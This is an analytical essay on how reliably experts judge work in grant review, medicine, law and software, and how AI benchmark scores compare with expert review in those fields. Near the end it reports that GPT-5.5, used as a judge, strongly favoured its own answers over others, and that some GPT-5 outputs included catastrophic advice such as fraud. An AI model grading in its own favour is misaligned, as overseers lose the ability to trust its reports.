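Reviewers of research grants do influence one another in this way. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), four specially assembled panels judged 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterwards, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them. Panel members had reminded one another what a score of 2 or 3 ought to mean, and the panels that spent longer on this converged more, although four panels are too few to establish a link. An organisation whose reviewers agree may therefore believe it has a clear standard, when another team would have agreed just as firmly on a different one.

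More reviewers would help, but a funder would need many. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) asked 412 scientists to review 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 reviews per proposal. They estimate that the usual three reviewers give a reliability of 0.2 for a proposal's overall impact, and that twelve would give 0.5. For judgements of a proposal's significance, reaching 0.5 would take at least 17 reviewers.

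NIH reviewers also score the investigator, and they agreed most on this score, with a reliability of about 0.3 from three reviews. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers were counting the applicant's publications and past grants. They point out that such counts are reliable but not necessarily valid. If they are right, reviewers agreed most when they could use a proxy instead of their own judgement.

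These reliabilities depend on the proposals as well as the reviewers. All 48 proposals eventually won funding, so none was hopeless. When proposals are about equally good, hardly any of the variation in scores comes from differences between them, and reliability falls towards zero even if the reviewers are sensible. *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive SIA Modules* (2024) shows this with grant reviews.

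Measured reliability can be low even when reviewers give similar scores, if scores vary little across applications. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected nearly 135,000 reviews from four funders and analysed about 89,000 of them. On a scale from 1 to 7, a reviewer's score differed from the application's mean by an average of 0.54 points at the Foundation Dam and 1.00 at the Kavli Trust, both Norwegian charities. Yet a single review was less reliable at Dam (0.18) than at Kavli (0.26), because scores at Dam were much more tightly bunched overall. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement among reviewers of European fellowship and training proposals, which would be hard to explain if reviewers could not judge proposals. A narrow range of scores is less of a concern in the NeurIPS results, because the chairs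 drew their samples from all submissions.

Experts may disagree and both be right, for example when one reviewer knows the statistics and another the biology. Hesselberg and colleagues expected specialists in an application's field to agree more than general panel members did, but the specialists' scores were about 15% further apart. Specialists may see more points to disagree on, or funders may send them the harder applications.

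Hesselberg and colleagues use a classification from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, who distinguish *level noise*, when one judge is harsher than another overall, *pattern noise*, when a judge is harsh about particular kinds of case, and *occasion noise*, when the same judge would give a different score on a different day. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement at the Norwegian funders, so retraining the harsh ones would achieve little. Occasion noise is the hardest to defend as a difference of perspective. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, reviewers who scored the same material again two weeks later were only moderately consistent with themselves.

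Review scores still partly predict how research will turn out. *Does peer review choose the best science?* looked at NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008 and found that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, after adjusting for the applicant's record. But *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* found that the scores predicted little among the better-rated grants. The two results are compatible because reviewers can tell strong proposals from weak ones but have trouble ranking the strong ones, which is what funders need when they can fund only one proposal in ten.

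### Checklists in medical examinations

If experts disagree on an overall score, the obvious remedy is to break the judgement into items that leave less to opinion. Medical schools have tried this for decades in an exam where candidates move between timed stations. At many stations, an actor plays a patient and an examiner fills in a checklist, noting, for example, whether the candidate asked about allergies. The examiner may also give an overall rating.

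Checklists can penalise expertise. In *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (1999), Hodges, Regehr and colleagues compared 14 medical students, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 practising family doctors, who each interviewed two actors for 15 minutes. The practising doctors got the best overall ratings but the worst checklist scores. A usual explanation is that experienced doctors recognise the problem early and skip questions they don't need, while students ask them all and get the marks.

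The practising doctors' diagnoses were not significantly more accurate than the students', which weakens that explanation. The cases may have been too easy to reveal a difference, or examiners may have given higher ratings to people who behaved like experienced doctors. The study shows that the two methods measured different things, but not that the overall rating measured the right one.

Regehr and colleagues had made a similar comparison with surgical trainees in *Comparing the psychometric properties of checklists and global rating scales* (1998). Experts' overall ratings were more consistent from one station to the next than checklist scores, and corresponded better to the trainees' level of training. Giving the examiners a checklist as well did not improve their ratings.

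A 2015 review of 45 studies by Ilgen and colleagues found a stronger case for checklists than critics had supposed. Examiners agreed with one another about equally well whether they used checklists or overall ratings. In a later series of examinations for hospital trainees in their first four years, both kinds of score rose equally with training at 13 of 27 stations. At only one station did the overall rating rise while the checklist score did not. This doesn't quite answer Hodges and colleagues, who found the reversal among doctors who had finished training, so checklists may track progress well until doctors no longer need them.

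How well a checklist works also depends on the task. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, 45 physicians performed an ultrasound examination of a healthy heart. The checklist and the overall rating both distinguished skill levels, but the checklist was more reliable. The required views of a healthy heart are known in advance, and the examiners graded each item on a five-point scale rather than yes or no. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* found that a checklist had poor reliability and a correlation of only 0.19 with the overall rating of the same 144 trainees. An emergency changes as the doctor deals with it, so a checklist written beforehand is more likely to reward the wrong step.

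### Lawyers and the results of their cases

Lawyers have made an unusually thorough attempt to put their skills into words. *Lawyer Effectiveness Before, During and After Law School* (Shultz and Zedeck, 2023) describes a project in which more than 2,000 lawyers, students, teachers, judges and clients helped produce 26 factors of effectiveness, from analysis and reasoning to working with others. Each factor has its own rating scale, and more than 700 examples of behaviour illustrate excellent or poor performance. Most of these descriptions put a skill into words without making it verifiable. A senior lawyer can use "Selects which facts in a situation are legally significant" to assess a junior one, but only if the senior lawyer already knows which facts are significant.

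American law schools choose students largely by college grades and the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which contains none of these scales. *Predicting Lawyer Effectiveness* (2011), Shultz and Zedeck's study of more than 3,000 graduates of two Californian law schools, concludes that college grades and LSAT scores predict first-year grades but mostly don't predict professional competence. Tests of personality, interests and practical judgement did better. The LSAT may have predicted competence poorly partly because both schools had already turned away most applicants with low scores, the same statistical effect as in the grant reviews. The study also measured competence through ratings by the lawyers themselves and people who had worked with them, and noise in those ratings would weaken their correlation with any test.

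A court's decision seems to avoid these problems, since nobody has to rate it. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked American lawyers to pick a case due for trial within a year, name the minimum result that would count as a win, and estimate their probability of getting it. They later learned the outcomes of 481 of the cases. The lawyers' average estimate was 64%, and 57% of them achieved their goal.

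A seven-point error in the average isn't bad, but the individual forecasts were much worse. Lawyers who put their chances at 45% or less gave an average estimate of 27% and succeeded 48% of the time. Civil lawyers who put their chances above 75% gave an average estimate of 81% and succeeded 63% of the time. The lawyers knew something about their prospects, but much less than the spread of their estimates suggests.

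Experience made no visible difference. Lawyers with more than ten years in practice achieved their goals 55% of the time and those with less 57%, and both groups were overconfident when they gave high estimates. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues also had some of the lawyers list reasons they might fail, then estimate their chances. This technique had worked in other settings, but here the average estimate was 64.3% with or without it. More experienced lawyers may take harder cases, which could hide some improvement, and many cases dropped out of the study because courts postponed the trials.

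Lawyers may fail to learn from outcomes partly because they misremember what they were trying to achieve. About 66% said afterwards that they had met their minimum goal. Two thirds of those who had missed it were pleased with the result anyway. Taking a side also seems to distort judgement. In experiments by Babcock and colleagues in the 1990s, students randomly assigned to one party in a dispute tended to overestimate the strength of that party's case.

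The result of a case is also a poor grade for the lawyer who handled it. In the study, 67% of prosecutors met their goals, compared with 44% of criminal defence lawyers. This doesn't show that prosecutors are better lawyers, because they can usually drop weak cases, while someone has to defend the accused even when the case against them is strong. Lawyers can also raise their success rate by setting easier goals. In the 59% of cases that ended in a settlement, nobody finds out whether the client would have done better by refusing, which is the important question.

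### Measuring programmers

Software companies have plenty of data on what programmers do, but the counts are easy to misread. A programmer may make many changes because the work is going well, or because the first attempt was wrong and needed several corrections. Forsgren, Storey and colleagues, in *The SPACE of Developer Productivity* (2021), argue that no single number can capture productivity. SPACE stands for satisfaction and well-being, performance, activity, communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow. They advise companies to measure at least three of these five dimensions, and to base at least one measure on asking people, so that companies can see when a gain in one dimension harms another.

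This advice is sensible and follows from Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument about bonuses. But SPACE is a framework rather than an experiment, and it has no rule for trading one dimension against another. A manager who learns that a team now makes more code changes, reviews fewer of its colleagues' changes and is about as satisfied as before still has to decide whether the team has improved.

In code review, programmers judge quality more directly. In a survey of open-source programmers, *Are We on the Same Page?* (2025), 83% agreed that reviews improve software, with almost no difference between those who submit changes and those who decide on them. The question was about review in general, so respondents could still disagree a good deal about particular changes.

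*Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2021) studied 49,694 reviews from two large open-source communities, OpenStack and Qt. Depending on the project, between 15% and 37% of the revisions in the comparison drew both positive and negative scores. In one case, the first reviewer approved a change and the second blocked it because its scope was too narrow. They argued for five days without agreeing. A month later the programmer, who had contributed several times before, abandoned the change and never submitted another to that project.

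These figures aren't comparable with the ones from NeurIPS, because code reviewers can see one another's scores. Reviewers who disagree with the first score have a reason to speak up, while those who agree may say nothing. The positive score came first in 70% of the disputed cases. Some disputes also weren't about the quality of the code. Among the abandoned changes, those with the strongest disagreements more often had outside problems, such as release timing or another programmer working on the same thing.

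When the positive and negative scores were equally strong, the project eventually accepted the change 71% of the time, often after the programmer had revised it. Acceptance doesn't show that the reviewers were right. But programmers can usually do what a code reviewer asks, while a conference reviewer's low score is closer to a final verdict, so early disagreement probably does less harm to a software project than to a conference.

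### When a formula does better than the expert

Disagreement between experts may mean that their skill is hard to write down, but it may also mean that they have less skill than they believe. Experts who disagree can't all be right, and an expert who answers the same question differently two weeks later isn't drawing on deep knowledge both times.

Expert judgement has not done well when checked against outcomes. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians with simple statistical rules at predicting such things as whether a prisoner would break parole or a patient would improve. A rule might add up a few facts about the person, each with a fixed weight, while the clinician considered the facts as a whole. In nearly every study, the rule did at least as well as the clinician.

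In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) compared clinicians' predictions with mechanical ones across 136 studies in medicine and psychology. The mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were clearly more accurate in a third to a half of the studies, and the clinicians were clearly more accurate in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. The clinicians' experience didn't change the pattern, and they often had more information than the formula. They did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person.

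*Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) poses an even greater problem for defenders of tacit judgement. Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinical psychologists who had judged from personality test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and fitted a simple formula to each psychologist's judgements without using the correct diagnoses. The formulas generally predicted those diagnoses slightly better than the psychologists they were based on, because they applied each psychologist's own policy consistently. On balance, the psychologists' departures from their formulas made their judgements less accurate.

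A senior engineer who feels that a design is wrong for the project may be in the same position. Spangher and colleagues exclude noise and personal preference from their tacit term, but judges can also share a mistake. A formula may predict a committee's decisions very well because all its members are impressed by a famous university. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of committees that would agree perfectly but choose badly because they accept whichever papers have the most references.

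Still, these results don't show that a formula could replace all of a professional's work. Somebody has to decide which facts go into the formula, and often has to judge the facts themselves. For example, a rule for predicting recovery may include how severe a patient's symptoms are, which a clinician has assessed. Meehl also gave an example of when to overrule a formula, in which it predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. However, clinicians too often believe they have found such an exception, and overrule formulas that were right.

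The studies also cover only questions with a recorded answer. Researchers can look up whether a prisoner broke parole, so they can fit a formula and compare its predictions with the clinician's. They can't do that for the significance of a research proposal, at least not when the panel meets. This limits what the evidence proves, but if experts are overconfident on questions we can check, we need some reason to trust their judgment on the others.

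### When intuition is worth trusting

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in expert judgement, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other people whose quick judgements were impressively good. They spent several years working together to find out where they disagreed, and in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they reported that they largely agreed. An expert's intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough for the available signs to predict what will happen, and the expert has had long practice in it with quick, clear feedback.

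Klein's firefighters meet both conditions, since buildings burn in fairly regular ways and a commander soon sees whether a decision worked. So do experienced nurses who notice that a premature baby is developing an infection before getting the blood test result, which then shows whether they were right. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters don't meet the first condition. Kahneman and Klein doubt that any amount of practice can produce real intuition in those fields, though a formula may still pick up weak regularities because it uses them consistently.

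People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about a doctor in early twentieth-century New York who was famous for spotting typhoid before the symptoms appeared. The doctor felt each patient's tongue without washing in between, which spread the disease and made the predictions come true.

They add that experts' confidence doesn't show whether the conditions hold, since people feel equally sure of real and imaginary patterns. The lawyers' results arrive months after the forecast and depend on judges and juries they can't control, and many of the lawyers no longer remember what they had hoped for. It isn't surprising that ten more years of experience taught them little about their chances. But expertise in one part of a job tells us little about the other parts. The same lawyers may have excellent intuitions about whether a witness is about to contradict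 an earlier statement, because they find out within minutes whether they were right.

Peer reviewers get worse feedback than the lawyers. A reviewer who rejects a paper seldom learns what happened to it, and if it later succeeds elsewhere, the reviewer can credit the revisions. Programmers get fast feedback about bugs and slow feedback about design, and those who change jobs every few years may never have to maintain the code they approved. We should therefore expect programmers to have good intuition about what will break soon and much weaker intuition about what will be hard to change in five years. None of the studies of code review tested this.

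The conditions help less when no later fact can show whether a judgment was right. Part of what reviewers mean by an important paper may be a community's standard, like the one for Collins's loaf of bread. A newcomer can learn such a standard from other people's reactions, quickly and with plenty of practice, so the intuition can be a perfectly good guide to what the community thinks without being evidence that the community is right. Each grant panel learned a different standard this way during a single meeting.

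### The hard parts of each profession

Adding judges can help where experts disagree, but not where the result comes late. The table sorts each profession's hardest competencies accordingly.

| Profession | Low agreement | A criterion that comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | How well an experienced doctor handled a consultation, where checklists and overall ratings gave opposite rankings; first impressions of a mammogram | Whether a hunch about a patient was right |
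| Law | Unknown, because the studies of lawyers did not have independent judges grade the same advice | Forecasting a case; advising a client whether to settle |
| Research | The significance of a proposal; which papers deserve special attention | Choosing work that will influence other researchers |
| Software | Whether a change has the right scope and should go in as it stands | Writing code that will be easy to maintain |

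Research is in the worst position because judging significance appears in both columns, in slightly different words. A funder could hire the 17 or more reviewers that Forscher and colleagues call for and get a fairly stable score, but it would then have to wait years to learn whether that score was related to the quality of the science.

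## AI work that passes the test and fails the expert: software, medicine and law

To find out what an automatic score misses, someone has to score the same piece of work both automatically and by expert judgment, because comparing experts with one another shows only how much they disagree. This is easy to do with AI output, which developers already score automatically and researchers can then show to a professional. The comparison is cleanest in software, where a program produces the automatic score and an expert can review AI code much as they would a colleague's.

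### Code that passes the tests and gets turned down

SWE-bench Verified is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, made up of 500 real problems from twelve open-source projects. The model sees the code as it was before anyone fixed the problem and writes its own fix, which counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how many of these fixes the projects would accept. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 pull requests from five models. The maintainers came from three of the twelve projects and did not know whether a person or a model had written the code.

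About half of the pull requests that passed the tests would not have been merged. Across all attempts, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores.

Both figures include a correction for the maintainers' own inconsistency. The maintainers reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had all accepted years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its pull requests accepted scored 50%. Without the correction, the gap is 35 points.

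The correction accounts for good work that the maintainers rejected, but not for bad work that they accepted. If they accept 68% of good pull requests and 10% of bad ones, a model with a 34% acceptance rate wrote good code only 41% of the time. But some maintainers may have recognised the original fixes, which would make the 68% too high and the corrected AI scores too low. Still, the maintainers' inconsistency could explain the whole gap only if they rejected more than 60% of good work.

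Some rejections were for code quality, meaning the code was long-winded or ignored the project's standards. In more serious cases, the change broke something else or didn't fix the problem, which are failures the tests were supposed to catch. The models also differed in ways their test scores didn't show. GPT-5 was substantially worse at code quality than Anthropic's models, and most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

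Human programmers usually get comments and try again, which is how many of the disputed changes that Hirao and colleagues studied were eventually accepted. The models had only one attempt at each problem, so METR does not claim that they were incapable of passing review. But small faults don't seem to explain most of the rejections. Even when METR counted as a pass any pull request that a maintainer considered more than 80% finished, the models scored only about half as well as they had on the tests.

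The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, so the size of the gap may be quite different for the models of late 2026. The changes studied were also small, with the original human fixes averaging about 17 lines.

An earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), used larger tasks but only 18. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of its attempts. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests and found none that a project could accept without changes. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or typing rules, two had other quality problems, and one didn't do what it was supposed to. The reviewers guessed that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, compared with the average of 1.3 hours the original programmers had spent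 on the tasks.

A program can find several of these problems by checking formatting and typing rules and measuring how much of the code the tests exercise. The automatic score missed them because it didn't include those checks. So the gap between passing the tests and satisfying a reviewer overstates how much of good programming a program can't check. Adding those checks would still leave code that is hard to read or breaks easily, and the maintainers in the larger study rejected many pull requests even though METR had told them to ignore missing tests.

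Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks than SWE-bench Verified. An automatic filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and no longer recommends using it. The engineers did not review the 445 tasks that the filter passed, which may include more broken ones.

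Some of the tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so a good solution would fail. The tests came from pull requests and were written to check one specific change, often after a long discussion that the model wasn't given. Other tests were too lax and passed incomplete work. The engineers identified lax tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the AI agents did so in only 4.1%.

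Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 70% of the tasks are sound, even a model that solved all of those would have to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. It might do so because a test was lax, or because it guessed a requirement that the instructions left out. Either way, part of the score doesn't measure what developers want to know. Lax tests that accept bad solutions also don't make up for overstrict tests that reject good ones. For SWE-bench Verified, METR found little sign of overstrict tests. It showed the maintainers a sample of attempts that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and they would have accepted a fix for only one of those problems.

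### Turning doctors' opinions into points

Medical advice has no test suite, so OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) uses doctors' opinions instead. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations about health, with a median of 11 per conversation. GPT-4.1 decides which criteria another model's reply meets. Doctors can put the criteria into words, but software can't verify them the way it verifies code with tests, so the automatic score is GPT-4.1's judgement.

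Later benchmarks changed this design. *ClinConsensus* has 30 criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese cases and uses two graders, the second supervised by physicians. PhysicianBench, as *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it, has AI agents work with electronic health records in 100 cases. A program checks whether the record ended up in the right state, and a rubric covers the reasoning and documentation.

The criteria that doctors agree on are easier for AI models to meet. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 67.2% on the whole of HealthBench, while the older GPT-4o scored 32.0%. On a subset of criteria that at least two doctors had validated, GPT-5 scored 95.7% and GPT-4o scored 88.7%. Most of the difference between the two models therefore came from criteria that a single doctor had written for a particular conversation.

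Doctors who accept a criterion may still apply it differently. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians who had applied 34 of these shared criteria to AI replies. In nearly every case two physicians judged the same reply, and they disagreed 22.5% of the time. They marked the criterion as met in 77% of judgements, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would have disagreed about 35% of the time. The actual rate was roughly a third lower than chance, almost exactly the same proportion as for the NeurIPS committees.

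Differences in how strict the doctors were overall accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in judgements, and the choice of criterion for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to the particular case, though some of that must be real differences between good and bad replies. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording, but they hardly changed when the medical question itself had no settled answer. Giving graders more information about the patient may therefore help more than rewriting the criteria, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

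OpenAI defends its automatic grader because it agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another. In HealthBench's own analysis, which used a different measure of agreement, both figures were between 55% and 75%. This is a lower standard than it sounds, because when doctors disagree for unrelated reasons, their differences tend to cancel out over thousands of replies, while any consistent bias a model has toward a certain style of reply remains.

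HealthBench Professional, a newer version, has 525 conversations in which clinicians ask for help with their work. Physicians wrote the rubrics, and the scoring adjusts for length because long replies tend to get higher marks. At its launch, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0 and the model underneath it 48.1. Other physicians, with unlimited time and web access, scored 43.7, less than half of the available points.

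The models may have written better replies. But the rubrics may also penalise experience, as the checklists that Hodges and colleagues studied seemed to. A doctor writing to a colleague may leave out what the colleague already knows, and lose points for it. Other doctors would have to compare the replies without a rubric to find out which explanation is right.

### When doctors compare the answers themselves

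Two studies from 2026 had doctors compare AI answers, and they reached opposite conclusions. Both tested OpenEvidence, a chatbot for doctors that draws on the medical literature, against general-purpose models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (Vishwanath and colleagues, 2026) found that the general-purpose models did better on exam questions, on HealthBench, and in a blinded review in which 12 clinicians judged answers to 100 real questions. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties, and OpenEvidence did best on accuracy, usefulness and three other qualities.

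Each study took its real questions from users of the kind of tool that won. Vishwanath and colleagues used questions doctors had asked a general-purpose model, and Feng and colleagues used questions doctors had asked OpenEvidence. The second study also included 187 HealthBench questions, on which specialists still preferred OpenEvidence, though by a smaller margin. A panel of AI judges had preferred the general-purpose models on HealthBench, but the studies used different versions of the models, so this isn't a clean test of rubrics against doctors.

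Both studies are open to doubt. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence accused the first team of hiding a conflict of interest and demanded a retraction, while the team stands by its work and its disclosures. OpenEvidence itself ran the survey for the second study and paid the physicians who took part. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% completed the evaluation.

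Feng and colleagues also gave the same comparisons to three AI models, without a rubric. The models generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but not about the order of the rest. Four systems form six pairs, so the correlation between two rankings gives a rough share of the pairs they order the same way.

| Judge | Correlation with the physicians' rankings | Approximate share of pairs in the same order |
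|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27 | 63% |
| Several models together | −0.07 | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.20 | 40% |

GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers, especially on accuracy, while the physicians ranked those answers last. Combining the models did not remove this kind of error. Grading is easier in HealthBench because the rubric specifies what to look for, and this may be the main benefit of having doctors write one.

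The physicians weren't an ideal standard either. Pairs of them agreed 74% to 77% of the time, but Feng and colleagues counted any two ratings within one step of each other on a five-step scale as agreement, and random ratings would agree 52% of the time by that definition. On a stricter measure, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was between 0.23 and 0.38 for most qualities and only 0.09 for how easy an answer was to verify. Every system also won on accuracy more often than it lost when its answer was the longer one. Longer answers may contain more correct information, but physicians who spend about two minutes on a comparison may also take length as a sign of care.

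Nobody in these studies examined a patient. HealthBench grades the text of a reply, so a model can get credit for telling someone with chest pain to go to hospital, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether the person went or what the doctors there found. It also can't show whether a doctor who felt the patient's abdomen would have asked a different question. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a Kenyan study, cites findings that models which excel in exams struggle to gather the right information and to fit into clinical work. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* attributes the gap between clinicians and AI graders mainly to knowledge of the local setting that clinicians have and the rubric lacks, and suggests that giving the models Rwandan guidelines and details of local diseases might narrow it.

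The largest omission is what happens to patients. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that there is too little evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patient outcomes. Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a medical research centre, replied in effect that this is too much to expect of the specialised tools, because they are reference works, which nobody expects to affect outcomes by themselves. His argument is fair when a doctor looks up a drug dose, but less convincing when a doctor asks for a second opinion on a difficult case, which Rodman also does, with a general-purpose model.

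### Legal work with sixty criteria per task

Legal benchmarks rely on rubrics even more heavily. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes a benchmark from Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, with more than 1,200 tasks and 75,000 criteria written by experts, or about 62 criteria per task. In one task, the model reads the contracts of a company that someone wants to buy and reports which ones the sale would affect.

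Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) gives results for 28 models on a private set of 120 such tasks. The best, Claude Fable 5, met 93.6% of the criteria but met all of them on only 17 tasks (14.2%). Thirteen models did not meet all the criteria on any task. These scores are from July 2026 and are not comparable with newer ones because Artificial Analysis has since revised the benchmark.

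Both numbers describe the same documents. A model that meets 93.6% of 62 criteria misses about four. If the misses were random, less than 2% of its documents would be perfect. The actual figure is 14.2%, so the misses cluster in some tasks. Whether they matter depends on which criteria the model misses. A partner can quickly correct a badly laid-out table, but if the report omits a contract that lets the target's largest customer leave, the client may pay too much for the company.

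The stricter score also depends heavily on the grader, which here was a single model. If that model wrongly failed 1% of the criteria that a document met, a flawless document with 62 criteria would get full marks only 54% of the time. The low share of documents with full marks therefore partly reflects the grader, and 14.2% is not a reliable estimate of how much AI legal work a partner would accept.

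*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics against lawyers' overall preferences. For each of 30 tasks from an earlier Harvey benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three versions of a document, using prompts designed to make them differ in quality. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience had confirmed that prompting produced realistic differences. Practising lawyers then scored the documents against expert-written rubrics and also chose which they preferred in paired comparisons.

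The preferences matched the intended order much more closely than the rubrics did, with an average per-task correlation of 0.908 compared with 0.150. The comparisons also took the lawyers less than half as long as the rubrics. Preferences again did better when Yang and colleagues replaced the lawyers with AI graders.

A single lawyer's preference was much less reliable than 0.908 suggests, matching the intended order about 67% of the time, compared with 54% for a pair of rubric scores. But lawyers compared each pair of documents about 17 times, and the majority of 17 people who are each right two-thirds of the time is usually right. These results provide some of the evidence on agreement that the studies of human lawyers lacked, and they closely resemble the evidence from research and medicine.

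An obvious weakness of the result is that Yang and colleagues created the differences between the documents themselves. Their prompts may have changed a document's tone and organisation, which readers notice at once when they see two versions side by side, but left in most of the facts required by the rubric. If so, the lawyers recognised a real difference that the rubrics were not meant to measure. A rubric might still be a better way to find out which document misstates a deadline.

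Harvey reports the opposite. Its *Expanding Big Law Bench* calls scores on expert-written criteria the most accurate measure of what models can do, because models that improve on them usually turn out to be more useful to lawyers. Harvey is describing its own benchmark and product, but its finding and the earlier one could both be true. Rubric scores averaged over many tasks may be good at showing that one model is much better than another, even if they are bad at ranking three similar drafts of one document.

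Lawyers' mistakes also differ in how easy they are to check, and a total score doesn't show the difference. A program with a database of cases can confirm that a cited case exists and that a quotation is accurate. Someone has to read the case to tell whether it supports the argument, though a rubric can list what to look for. Deciding whether the client should make that argument at all is a matter of strategy, and a rubric can cover it only if its author has already decided what the right strategy is.

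The tasks that Yang and colleagues used have the same range. One is to chart, word for word, everything a witness said about the harm they suffered, which a program could largely check. Another is to draft a clause that favours the client more than the existing one. A grader can use a rubric to check that the new wording shifts costs to the other side, but a clause can be so favourable that the other side refuses to sign. An experienced negotiator has a sense of where that point is. Nobody in the study negotiated the clause, so neither the rubrics nor the preferences could show whether the drafter had judged that point correctly.

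### What a blinded preference can measure

If rubrics miss part of what experts value, a developer can skip them and ask experts which piece of work they prefer. OpenAI did this in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and software development. These professionals had 14 years of experience on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

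In the original results, the experts judged the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to have done at least as well as the professional 47.6% of the time. By February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the professionals and Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better. Yet AI's effects on the economy remained muted, and Epoch AI concludes that the benchmark had failed as an early sign of automation. The slow spread of any new technology could explain some of that, and what the comparisons leave out could also explain some of it.

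An expert's preference combines everything the expert noticed, so GDPval is more sensitive than a rubric to the many small things that make a document look professional. Experts liked Claude's layout and GPT-5's accuracy, and GPT-5 lost mostly because of formatting. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its documents for formatting errors, its win rate rose by five points. A model can therefore gain on its rivals without getting any better at law or nursing.

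A win rate doesn't show how bad the losses are either. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review the work on which GPT-5 had lost. The experts rated about 29% of it unfit for use or worse, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In 23% of cases, they thought the model's work was better after all. GPT-5 lost on about 60% of tasks, so the catastrophic failures amount to nearly 2% of everything it produced. That 2% may well matter more than the other 98% to a firm deciding whether to use the model unsupervised, but the win rate counts a catastrophic failure the same as a narrow loss.

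Someone therefore has to check the work, and this removes most of the saving. GPT-5 finished a task about 90 times faster than a professional, who needed 404 minutes on average. Checking the result took an expert 109 minutes. If the expert does the task from scratch whenever the model's version is worse, the average time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

which makes the expert only 1.12 times faster than without the model. The calculation is hard on the model, since an expert could often repair its work instead of starting again, but it also leaves out the cost of mistakes that the expert misses. It gives some real numbers for Catalini and colleagues' argument that checking becomes the scarce part of a job.

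Automatic grading would remove the 109 minutes if it worked. Two experts who compared the same work agreed 71% of the time, and OpenAI's grading model agreed with the experts 66% of the time. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a later study that used GDPval tasks, found that three AI judges agreed with one another on 72% to 77% of comparisons. The AI judges had a rubric and the two studies compared different work, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But they suggest that models may agree with one another more often than experts agree with one another or with models. A company that used one model to check another's judgment could therefore run into the shared errors that Catalini and colleagues warn about.

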